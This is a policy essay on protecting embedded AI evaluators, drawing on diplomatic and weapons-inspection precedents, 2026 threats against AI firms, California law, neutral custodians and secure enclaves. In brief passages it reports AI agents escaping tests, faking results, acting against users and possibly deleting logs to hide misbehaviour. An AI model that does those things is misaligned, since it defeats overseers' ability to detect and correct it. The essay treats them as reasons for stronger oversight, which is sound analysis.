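Article 30 gives a diplomat's home the same protection as the embassy, and Article 37 covers family members in the household unless they are citizens of the host state. Under Articles 44 and 45, the host must help diplomats leave even if war breaks out, and must provide transport if they need it. It must also keep protecting the empty embassy and its archives. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to keep warning an evaluator about threats connected with her work after ending her access.

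### The Tehran hostages judgment

The International Court of Justice (1980) applied these articles after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. On 1 November 1979, Iranian forces had protected the embassy from about 5,000 demonstrators. Three days later, several hundred armed militants broke in during a smaller demonstration, and the Iranian guards reportedly disappeared. The attack lasted about three hours. Embassy staff repeatedly called the Iranian Foreign Ministry for help, and the senior American diplomat, who was at the ministry, asked in person, but Iran sent nobody in time.

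The Court treated the attack and the months of captivity separately. It lacked evidence that the militants had been acting for the Iranian state when they broke in. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States, but the Court thought this too general to count as an order.

Iran was still responsible for its own failure to act. It knew its obligations, knew from the calls that the embassy needed help, and had the means to provide it. The Court inferred that Iran had the means partly from its response to similar incidents. In February 1979 government forces had quickly freed the same embassy after an earlier attack, and within two days of the November seizure Iran had ended a militant occupation of an Iraqi consulate.

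Iran's responsibility grew on 17 November, when Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former shah. The Court held that the Iranian authorities, by approving the occupation and deciding to prolong it, had made it an act of the state and the militants agents of the state.

Iran did not appear before the Court, but it sent letters complaining of 25 years of American interference, and its leaders called the embassy a centre of espionage. The Court found that Iran had not proved these claims and that, even if proved, they would not have justified the seizure, because Iran could have expelled suspected spies or broken off diplomatic relations. An AI developer that suspects an evaluator of leaking can likewise send her away, but it should still protect her while she is on its premises.

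The judges unanimously ordered Iran to release the hostages, give them the means to leave and hand the embassy to a third state. They also forbade Iran to put the diplomats on trial or make them testify. They held by twelve votes to three that Iran owed compensation, and they left the amount to be decided later.

Iran ignored the judgment. It released the last 52 hostages in January 1981, after 444 days, under a deal brokered by Algeria. The Court never set the amount of reparations. In 2015 the US Congress authorised payments to the hostages of up to $10,000 for each day of captivity, from an American fund. The judgment is good evidence of what a host owes its guests, though it gives little reason to think a court can enforce that duty against a determined host.

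No court would apply the Tehran judgment directly to a company, but the judgment's reasoning could help in drafting a contract. Suppose an employee who is angry about a critical report posts an evaluator's home address on the company's internal forum. Although the company didn't order this, it would be at fault if it knew about the post and left it up, especially if it had removed an executive's address within minutes the month before. If a manager then endorsed the post and used it to press the evaluator for changes to the report, the company would share responsibility for the harassment itself.

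### Guards outside and inside the gate

Host police usually guard the street and gate of an embassy, while the embassy's country protects the inside with its own guards, locks and alarms. This suits both countries, because host police can't enter without consent and a foreign state can't patrol the host's streets.

The inner defences mainly serve to delay attackers. In Tehran, the militants needed more than two hours to reach the upper floor of the main building, which had steel doors, and another hour to take the main vault. The staff used the time to call for help and destroy some of the files. Iran sent no one, although three hours would have been plenty of time for help to arrive.

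Relying on the host for protection also fails when the host wants to help but can't. In 2012, the Libyan government had little control over Benghazi, and the US mission there relied on a local militia for armed guards. Attackers overran the mission and killed four Americans, including the ambassador.

Embedded evaluators have no physical security of their own, because the developer or its contractor controls every door between them and the street. The security firm Allied Universal supplies Anthropic's guards, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. When Allied Universal warned in 2026 that its guards might strike, Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. The union said it had not called a strike vote.

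Sending people home was a sensible precaution, but it would affect evaluators more than staff if the evaluators' equipment had to stay in the building, as it did in OpenAI's summer pilot. A two-day closure would have stopped that review altogether.

### Inspectors under fire

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the same personal inviolability that Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives diplomats. United Nations policy makes the host government primarily responsible for the safety of UN staff. But in a war, the host may not control the road to the site, or may be the party the inspectors suspect.

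In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent a team to investigate reports of chlorine attacks in Syria. The Syrian government agreed to provide security as far as the edge of the territory it controlled. On 27 May, during a ceasefire that both sides had accepted, the team drove towards Kafr Zita, an opposition-held town. A roadside bomb hit the leading vehicle, and gunmen later detained some of the team for a time. The whole team returned safely, but without reaching the town. The investigators instead interviewed 37 people outside Syria. In December they concluded with high confidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in Kafr Zita and two other places.

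Four years later, an OPCW team arrived in Damascus a week after a reported chemical attack on the town of Douma. Syrian forces and their Russian allies controlled the area by then, and Russian military police were to escort the inspectors there. UN security staff visited first, on 17 April, to check whether it was safe. They met a large crowd at one site and came under gunfire at another, where someone also set off an explosive. The inspectors did not enter Douma until 21 April, two weeks after the attack.

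American officials feared that Russia had used the delay to tamper with evidence, which Russia denied. The gunfire shows that the danger was real, but the inspectors depended for their safety on the allies of a government accused of the attack, so they could not easily tell how much of the delay was necessary. They collected samples and in 2019 found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

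At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops occupied in March 2022, no single host can protect the inspectors. The IAEA has kept a small team there since September 2022. To relieve the team, the agency had to take people across the front line, where each army controlled the road on its own side. On 10 December 2024, a drone hit and badly damaged an IAEA vehicle during one of these rotations, but nobody was hurt. Ukraine and Russia blamed each other. Monitoring continued, but fighting delayed the next rotation for weeks in early 2025, so the experts at the plant had to stay longer than planned.

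The IAEA's inspectors in Iran were in Tehran when Israel, and later the United States, bombed the country in June 2025. Iran was responsible for protecting them, but it could not stop the air strikes. It also grew hostile to the agency, accusing it of helping to justify the attack. An Iranian newspaper called for the execution of the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi. Iran said the inspectors themselves were in no danger. After Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, the team left safely on 4 July. The agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A few inspectors returned in August, but not to the sites that had been bombed.

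All four teams survived, but three of the four inspections lost time or access. An AI company's office is far safer than Douma, but the company could also cite a threat as a reason to close a floor on the day an evaluator had planned to interview the team there. She could reasonably ask the company to give its reason in writing, let her hold the interviews by video, and preserve the records she had meant to see. None of this would put anybody at risk, even if the threat was real.

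### Three inspectors killed by their host

Examiners may also be attacked by the people they are inspecting. On 21 June 2000, four government inspectors visited a sausage factory in San Leandro, California, whose owner, Stuart Alexander, had long quarrelled with the authorities over food safety rules. Alexander shot dead Jean Hillery and Thomas Quadros, who worked for the US Department of Agriculture, and William Shaline, who worked for the state. He chased the fourth inspector, Earl Willis, down the street and fired at him, but Willis escaped. The factory's own security cameras recorded the killings. A jury convicted Alexander of murder in 2004, and he died in prison the following year, under a death sentence.

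After the killings, the department's inspection service put more emphasis on training staff to recognise and report threats. It now tells inspectors who feel they are in danger to leave first and report afterwards. The service can also withhold or suspend inspection without warning if anyone at a plant assaults or threatens an inspector. Most meat plants can't legally sell their products without federal inspection, so a threat can shut down the business.

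Federal criminal law is a further deterrent. Assaulting a federal official at work carries up to 20 years in prison if the attacker uses a deadly weapon or injures the official. Other statutes cover the murder of officials and threats against them and their families. Staff of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, would have this protection if they visited a developer. METR's researchers generally would not, though the law also covers people assisting a federal official. Anyone who attacked them would still face ordinary state charges.

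Nothing suggests that an AI executive is likely to shoot an evaluator, but evaluators have less leverage than meat inspectors after a threat. A meat inspector who walks out can stop production, whereas an AI company can continue training and selling its models if its evaluators leave.

### Threats against AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after learning of a possible threat from a man once associated with an activist group, WIRED reported. The incidents became more serious the following April:

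| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to reports | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" | No arrest reported by late October | Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) |
| 10 April | A man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, then struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building and kill those inside | Police arrested a suspect, who has pleaded not guilty | Exame |
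| 12 April | Two people fired shots outside Altman's home | Both pleaded not guilty | World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」* |
| 15 April | A man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" | No violence or arrest | Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* |

The attack of 10 April is the most relevant to evaluators, because it reached an office as well as a home. Associated Press' *Police arrest a suspect in a Molotov attack* (2026) reports that the two emergency calls came less than an hour apart. Officers recognised the man at the headquarters and detained him, and nobody was hurt. According to Exame, he was carrying kerosene and a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

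Ordinary employees have received threats too. Ellis and colleagues found police records of several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In one case, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. Both companies now ask staff not to show where they work. World Journal reported that OpenAI tells them not to wear its logo outside the office and Anthropic reminds them to hide their badges when they leave.

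These incidents are serious, but there is little sign that anyone is coordinating them. Exame reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no link between the attack on Altman's home and the shooting in Indianapolis. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not establish a movement. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), which tracks opposition to data centres, found that explicit and credible threats made up only a fraction of posts.

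No public report appears to describe a threat against an embedded evaluator. The events of April show that evaluators who work in a developer's building share the risk that someone will attack it, but whether anyone would target them specifically is a guess. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had written that AI would lead to human extinction, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). Someone with that fear might see evaluators as allies, or might think they make a dangerous company look respectable. A shareholder who lost money after a critical report might also be angry with them. It would be sensible to plan for both kinds of hostility, though neither has been observed.

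Spies are a better-documented danger. OpenAI's training warns staff about strangers who offer money, friendship or romance to get information. An evaluator who has worked at two developers would be an attractive target, though again there is no public report of this happening.

### What California law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, where California law requires whoever controls a property to take reasonable care for the safety of people on it, including visiting evaluators as well as employees. The duty to protect people from criminals is weaker than the duty to protect them from physical hazards such as a loose stair.

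In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), an intruder raped a woman in the shop where she worked. The California Supreme Court held that the shopping centre had no duty to hire guards because it had no notice of similar crimes on the property. In later cases, the court required less evidence of danger when the precaution was less burdensome. In 2005 it held that a restaurant whose staff could see a gang attacking a customer had a duty to at least call the emergency services.

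After April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to argue that they could not foresee another intruder. A court would probably expect them to control their doors, keep guards at the entrance and call the police promptly, all of which they seem to do already. A court would be much less likely to hold them responsible for an attack on an evaluator at home or on the train, because the companies control neither place.

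Evaluators' legal protection may also depend on who pays them. California courts presume that a company that hires a contractor delegates responsibility for the workers' safety to that contractor, with exceptions for hidden dangers and work the company controls. Anthropic pays Accenture, so it might raise this defence against an injured Accenture evaluator. It would have more trouble raising it against a METR evaluator, because METR takes no payment for its evaluations. No court appears to have decided such a case.

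Since July 2024, most California employers have also needed a written plan to prevent workplace violence. Among other things, the plan must explain how the employer will:

- identify and correct hazards
- receive reports of violence without punishing whoever makes them
- alert staff to an emergency and get help
- coordinate with other employers whose staff share the workplace

The employer must train its staff every year and keep a log of violent incidents, including threats. METR is also an employer and has to protect its researchers wherever they work, so it has a good reason to ask for Anthropic's plan. The state's workplace safety agency can penalise a company for a hazard on a site it controls, even if only another employer's staff are exposed to it.

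But the law does not cover staff who work from a place of their own choosing that their employer doesn't control, which usually includes their homes. It also doesn't clearly require a developer to tell an evaluator that someone has threatened her by name when there is no emergency at the office. California does let an employer ask a court for a restraining order on behalf of its staff, and for this purpose "employee" includes contractors and volunteers who perform services at the workplace. A developer could argue that this definition covers embedded evaluators.

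An injured evaluator could claim workers' compensation through her own employer without proving that anyone was at fault, and could still sue the developer if its carelessness had contributed, but both remedies only compensate her for harm that has already happened.

### What the agreements leave out

Infobae and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* both describe METR's terms at Anthropic in some detail but don't mention physical protection. The published terms of OpenAI's agreements don't appear to cover it either. The companies may have agreed on protection privately, and they would be right to keep guard schedules and home addresses secret. They could still publish who is responsible for warning whom about threats and who pays for protection.

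Warnings should come first because they take almost no effort. If a guard turns away a man who walks into the lobby with an envelope addressed to an evaluator, the company's security team may assume the matter is over, while the evaluator walks home that evening without knowing about it. A contract could require the developer to tell her and her organisation within an hour and to show them the message. To avoid passing on every angry email, the developer could apply the same threshold it uses for its own staff. The evaluator's organisation should have the same duty to warn the developer, because a threat sent to METR's office might also endanger people at Anthropic.

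Protecting an evaluator on her journeys and at home needs more care, because it could let the developer monitor her private life. A car and driver provided by the developer would be safer than a late train, but the developer would then know where she goes after work. If its security team installed cameras at her home, the footage might show an employee who had come to talk in private. Her own organisation should therefore choose the driver and the alarm firm. The developer needs to know only that she has protection and which number to call in an emergency.

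Someone has to pay for examiners' protection. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing reported $2.7 million for "personal security services" for staff, including Amodei, according to World Journal. Evaluation groups have much smaller budgets. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, so those nonprofits would presumably also have to pay for any extra protection unless a separate agreement covered it.

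It would be fairer for the developer to pay for the evaluator's protection, since she is exposed to danger in its building and because of its business. The payment need not compromise her independence if the amount is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what she finds. It should also continue for some months after she leaves, because she may not be threatened until her report is public, and by then the developer may be reluctant to help her.

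## Who could run the security instead of the developer

A developer can protect an evaluator well for months and still fail her when she finds something damaging. Suppose she opens a test result from June showing that a safeguard failed in 40 of 200 trials, although the developer's August risk report calls the safeguard reliable. Ninety minutes later, her account stops working. The developer tells her that someone used her password from an unfamiliar address and that it is investigating a security incident.

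The company may be telling the truth, since attackers stole a digital key from METR earlier in 2026. But she would get the same message if a manager had noticed what she was reading. No public report describes such a suspension. The closest real case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over how they handled information.

Someone has to preserve the test result and decide whether the suspension was justified, quickly enough for the evaluation to continue. Who does this, and how fast, depends on who runs the security.

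### The developer, bound by a contract

Today the developer runs the security and a contract limits what it may do. This is the cheapest arrangement, because the guards and computers are already there. In the example, the test result would stay on the company's own servers. The contract could require the company to save a protected copy whenever it suspends an evaluator, and to give its reasons in writing within a day. American law also deters companies from destroying evidence, but only if somebody is likely to sue. If a company deliberately destroys electronic evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit it should have expected, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable.

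The company would also decide whether its own suspension was justified, unless the contract names an arbitrator. Arbitration can be fairly fast. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce aims to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and the arbitrator should then rule within five days. The International Chamber of Commerce allows 15 days for the ruling, which would take up more than a third of Transluce's six-week assessment.

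The published agreements don't appear to let anyone other than the developer run the security. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "security risks", and it can decide what counts as one. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on so much of what outsiders may examine. The three dismissed researchers say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things, according to thezvi. They have a grievance against the company, but an unexplained suspension would be a good example of their concern.

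### The evaluators' own room and laptops

The developer could keep control of the guards, outer doors and network but give evaluators a room that the developer's staff may not enter without them, except in an emergency. The evaluators would read the developer's records on one of its terminals in that room. They would write their notes on computers that their own organisation runs and that never connect to the developer's network.

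In American patent lawsuits, a secured room is already used to protect one side's secrets. Under a model order of the federal court that covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, a company shows its source code to the other side's experts on a computer without internet access. The company may watch the experts, but only to make sure they don't copy or transmit the code.

In the example, the company could switch off the terminal, but the evaluator's colleagues would still have her notes and any digital fingerprint she had made of the test result. The evaluators could also keep copies of important records in a safe with two locks. The company would hold one key and the evaluators the other, so neither could remove the copies alone. But the company would still decide whether to restore her account, and it could lock the whole team out of the building.

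The developer would have to trust the evaluators' own security. Apollo Research has published norms for sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical and controlling access to its systems and offices. An outside firm could check whether an evaluation group follows such rules and tell the developer only whether the group passed. METR could afford this, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to its funding update. A smaller group might need help paying for it.

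### A custodian chosen by both sides

A neutral custodian, such as a forensics firm, could hold a copy of every record that evaluators open. Similarly, when an English court lets one company search another's premises for evidence, an independent solicitor supervises the search and explains the order to the people there.

The custodian could hold the copies without being able to read them. The company's system could encrypt each record as the evaluator opened it, then divide the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In simplified form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The company, the evaluators and the custodian each get one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but one point gives no information about the key because lines through that point can cross the axis at any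 height. The custodian couldn't read or sell the records by itself, and the company couldn't stop the custodian and evaluators from opening them together.

By 3.30 p.m. on the Tuesday in the example, the custodian would have had the June test result for an hour and a half. If it also received the login records, it could check whether anyone had really used the evaluator's password from elsewhere, and decide within about a day. In the meantime, it could let her work on a new account with someone watching.

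Outside copies would also protect the developer from its own models. In a post of 6 October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and argued that companies should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. An agent that gained administrator rights at the company could delete a log there, but it couldn't delete the custodian's copy without also breaking into the custodian's systems.

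The arrangement would be expensive. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four or five employees, because a week has 168 hours. The store of copies would also give thieves another target. And it may be hard to find a firm with the right skills that doesn't also hope to win business from AI companies. The two sides could each strike firms off a list, as parties to an arbitration often do with candidates, but this would work only if the list included some suitable firms.

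### Government buildings and officials

From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury, England, examined the code in equipment that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei made for British phone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but from 2014 a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw its work and reported on it every year. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Among other problems, the centre could not confirm that the code it examined matched the software running in the networks. So a host can own and fund an examination that embarrasses it, provided somebody else oversees the work and publishes the results.

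Officials can also have legal powers to preserve evidence. In May 2006 European Commission officials searched the Munich offices of the energy company E.ON for evidence of anti-competitive conduct. They locked documents in a room overnight and sealed the door. The next morning the seal showed signs of having been broken. E.ON offered other explanations, including vibrations and a cleaning fluid, but the Commission fined it €38 million and the EU's courts upheld the fine. The Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had entered the room.

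An official with those powers could copy the June test result on Tuesday afternoon, and her agency could rule on the suspension, subject to appeal. But if the agency had nobody at the company, it might take weeks to open a case.

Governments also make mistakes. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the more experienced testers, took three days to notice that models it was testing had gone beyond the test. Hurel and colleagues note that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. A developer could also reasonably fear that officials would pass its secrets to an intelligence agency, as American intelligence exploited the inspections in Iraq. Evaluators who want to criticise the government's use of AI might not feel safe in a government building.

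### Remote testing in a secure enclave

A secure enclave would let evaluators test a model without visiting the developer or holding a copy of the weights. In a typical design, it works like this:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on a test program and compute its digital fingerprint.
2. A processor loads the program into a part of memory that it keeps encrypted, so that even the computer's administrator can't read it.
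3. The processor computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip.
4. Both sides check the signature and fingerprint. The developer then sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in her questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed on.

The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. If a developer learned the test questions, it could train its model to pass. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has run a small trial of a secure enclave meant to protect both sides' secrets, working with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute and using an old public model in place of Claude.

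An enclave can protect weights even if the test program contains hidden instructions to leak them, because both sides can limit how much data comes out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the enclave released at most one megabyte a day, leaking all the weights would take about 2,700 years. Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, since one sentence may be enough to reveal a training method.

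Enclaves offer weaker protection against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers showed they could defeat enclaves on several widely used processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory. The device cost about $50 in one attack and less than $1,000 in another. Chipmakers generally don't promise protection against such attacks. This is a serious weakness if the enclave is in the developer's own data centre, because the developer has the best chance to open the case. The machine should therefore be in a data centre that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls.

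Evaluators using an enclave also see only what somebody loads into it. Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" in 2025 and treated enclaves as one of several safeguards for remote work. Developers have since shown that on-site work is feasible. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", which would examine partly trained models, the rewards used in training and how the developer responded to warning signs. An enclave could hold the models and the rewards, but evaluators couldn't learn from it whether engineers dismiss alerts on Friday evenings or whether a manager discourages them from writing things down.

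In the example, the evaluator would probably never have seen the June test result, because the company would have had no reason to load it. If the company cut her off, she would keep any results the enclave had already released. Only the company would decide whether she could run more tests, unless a contract gave that power to someone else.

### How the five compare

The ratings below are rough, because no AI developer appears to have tried all of these arrangements, and much would depend on the details.

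| Who runs the security | Developer's secrets | Evaluator's confidentiality | Completeness of evidence | Cost | Time to settle the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with contractual limits | Well protected | Weak | Depends on the developer | Lowest | 5 to 15 days with emergency arbitration; otherwise no limit |
| Developer outside, evaluators in their own room | Slightly more exposed | Good for notes, weak for searches on company terminals | Copies in the safe survive | Low | The same |
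| Neutral custodian | Exposed at a second site, though a divided key helps | Good | Good for every record that evaluators have opened | High | About a day |
| Government | Depends on the government | Good against the developer, less so against the state | Best if officials can search and seal | High, mostly for taxpayers | Hours with officials on site, otherwise weeks |
| Secure enclave | Weights very well protected | Good for test questions | Good on the model, poor on the company | Moderate | No limit without a separate agreement |

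A combination would probably work best. The developer could keep control of the doors and guards, the evaluators could keep their notes on their own laptops, and a custodian could hold copies of the records the evaluators open. An enclave would suit the few tests that need the model's weights. The most important part is sending an encrypted copy of each opened record to a place where the developer can't delete it, which even a small company could afford.

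### What the law adds

Experts told Reuters in October that without agreed standards and legislation, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. The EU AI Act already allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance or investigate serious risks (European Commission, *Article 92*, as amended to 27 July 2026). The office can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

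According to the text reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*, a request for access must state its legal basis and reasons, the deadline for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has also written detailed rules for these evaluations. The draft let it request model weights, internal access and access to the model's hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final regulation opens by restating the power to request access to a model. But Article 92 doesn't let experts enter an office unannounced, seal a room or question staff, all of which Commission officials could do at E.ON. It also doesn't help a METR researcher whose account OpenAI has suspended, unless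 the Commission appointed her.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models (appendix 3.5, as explained in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki). A signatory is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outsiders who test released models in good faith. Suspending an account out of spite would be technical retaliation, but the promise doesn't cover most of the work of embedded evaluators, because most of what they study is not a released model.

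California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Neither rule gives an evaluator a right to stay in the building. The 2025 versions of two California bills deal with outside scrutiny more directly. SB 813 would have private bodies, designated by the state's attorney general, certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

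| Law or code | Does it grant entry? | Does it forbid obstruction? | Does it regulate evaluators' security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No, only access to the model | Fines for failing to give the Commission access | No, though the act elsewhere binds the Commission and its experts to confidentiality |
| EU code of practice | No general right | A promise not to retaliate, for tests of released models | Mainly concerns the developer's own security |
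| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | No | No, but it bans some false statements | No |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | No, but a developer could lose its certificate | Only through the certificate | Left largely to the certifying bodies |
| California AB 1405, 2025 version | No | No | Regulates auditors' conduct more than their security |

SB 813's approach is weaker than a duty to admit evaluators, because a developer could do without the certificate. But it would still discourage obstruction. If a developer had to prove to a certifying body that it had cooperated, an unexplained suspension of access might deprive it of a legal defence that matters far more to it than avoiding one awkward test result.

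### What state inspectors have and METR lacks

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency generally have immunity from lawsuits over their official work, but a developer can sue METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Even a weak case could take METR a lot of money and time to defend. METR also lacks the reciprocity that protected inspectors under the INF Treaty, where each side inspected the other.

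State inspectors can also complain to a body with the power to act. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. METR, an outside AI evaluator, can complain to the company's executives or to the press.

This advantage has limits. North Korea removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and cameras in December 2002 and expelled its inspectors at the end of the month. The Security Council did not get them back in, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. But the agency announced within days that it could no longer monitor the reactor. An evaluation group could make the same kind of announcement without legal immunity or the backing of a body like the Security Council, if its contract allowed it to speak publicly.

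### Publicity, resignation, arbitration and money

Public notice of refused access is the easiest substitute to arrange. Transluce already has the right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But readers may not know whether a refusal was unusual, so notices are more useful if one evaluator compares several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) compared Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so a refusal by one of them would have stood out. METR also states in the report that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

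Evaluators can also resign. Publicly traded American companies must report a financial auditor's resignation within four business days and disclose certain disagreements. They must also request and file a letter from the former auditor stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI evaluators would make a resignation hard to hide or misrepresent. The rule would be most effective once the large developers are publicly traded, because investors would notice a resignation. But resigning helps a company that wants the evaluator gone, so it makes sense only when staying would mislead people.

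An arbitrator can order the company to restore an account, and a court can enforce the order. Of the possible substitutes, arbitration helps the suspended evaluator most, because she needs her access back. Arbitration is usually confidential, so the contract should let the evaluators publish the outcome. The custodian's copy is also important, because an arbitrator can't do much about a record that no longer exists.

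Funding from outside the developer protects an evaluation group from losing its income after a critical report. METR's refusal to take compensation for its risk assessments, repeated in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, helps here. But independent funding doesn't guarantee access, since a developer can switch off METR's accounts without touching its $71 million.

### What evaluators want, and what developers could object to

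Evaluators' main proposals concern access and publication more than control of the building. On 30 September, Apollo Research published principles for assessments that test specific claims and report publicly on them. A day later it called for "persistent, deep access" to check whether models covertly pursue goals of their own. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

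Hurel and colleagues come closest to dividing the security itself, because they would have developers and evaluators share some of the controls. They want the two sides to agree on common terms and levels of access, adopt shared standards for secure access, and revise both as they learn from experience. This would reduce arguments about what counts as a security risk, but it doesn't settle who decides when the two sides disagree about a suspension.

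OpenAI says its procedures for the pilots "balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight" and assessors' independence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have responded publicly to the idea of a custodian or a room the developer can't enter, though they could raise some good objections.

Splitting a building's security between two teams leaves gaps. If a thief hid a device in the evaluators' room, the company's guards might not find it for weeks. The two sides could reduce this risk by searching the room together at random times, with an evaluator present and all notes locked away. The company could also object that one person has to be in charge during an attack. In July, OpenAI had to contain hundreds of agents, and it couldn't have waited for a custodian's permission to disconnect a computer. A company shouldn't have to wait for that permission, as long as the custodian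 already holds the records and an arbitrator can review the decision afterwards.

Developers would also be right to say that some information isn't theirs to share, because customers and employees have rights over it. The custodian's copies could leave out customer data, as METR's publications about its work at Anthropic already must. Leaving out a test result about the developer's own safeguard would be harder to justify.
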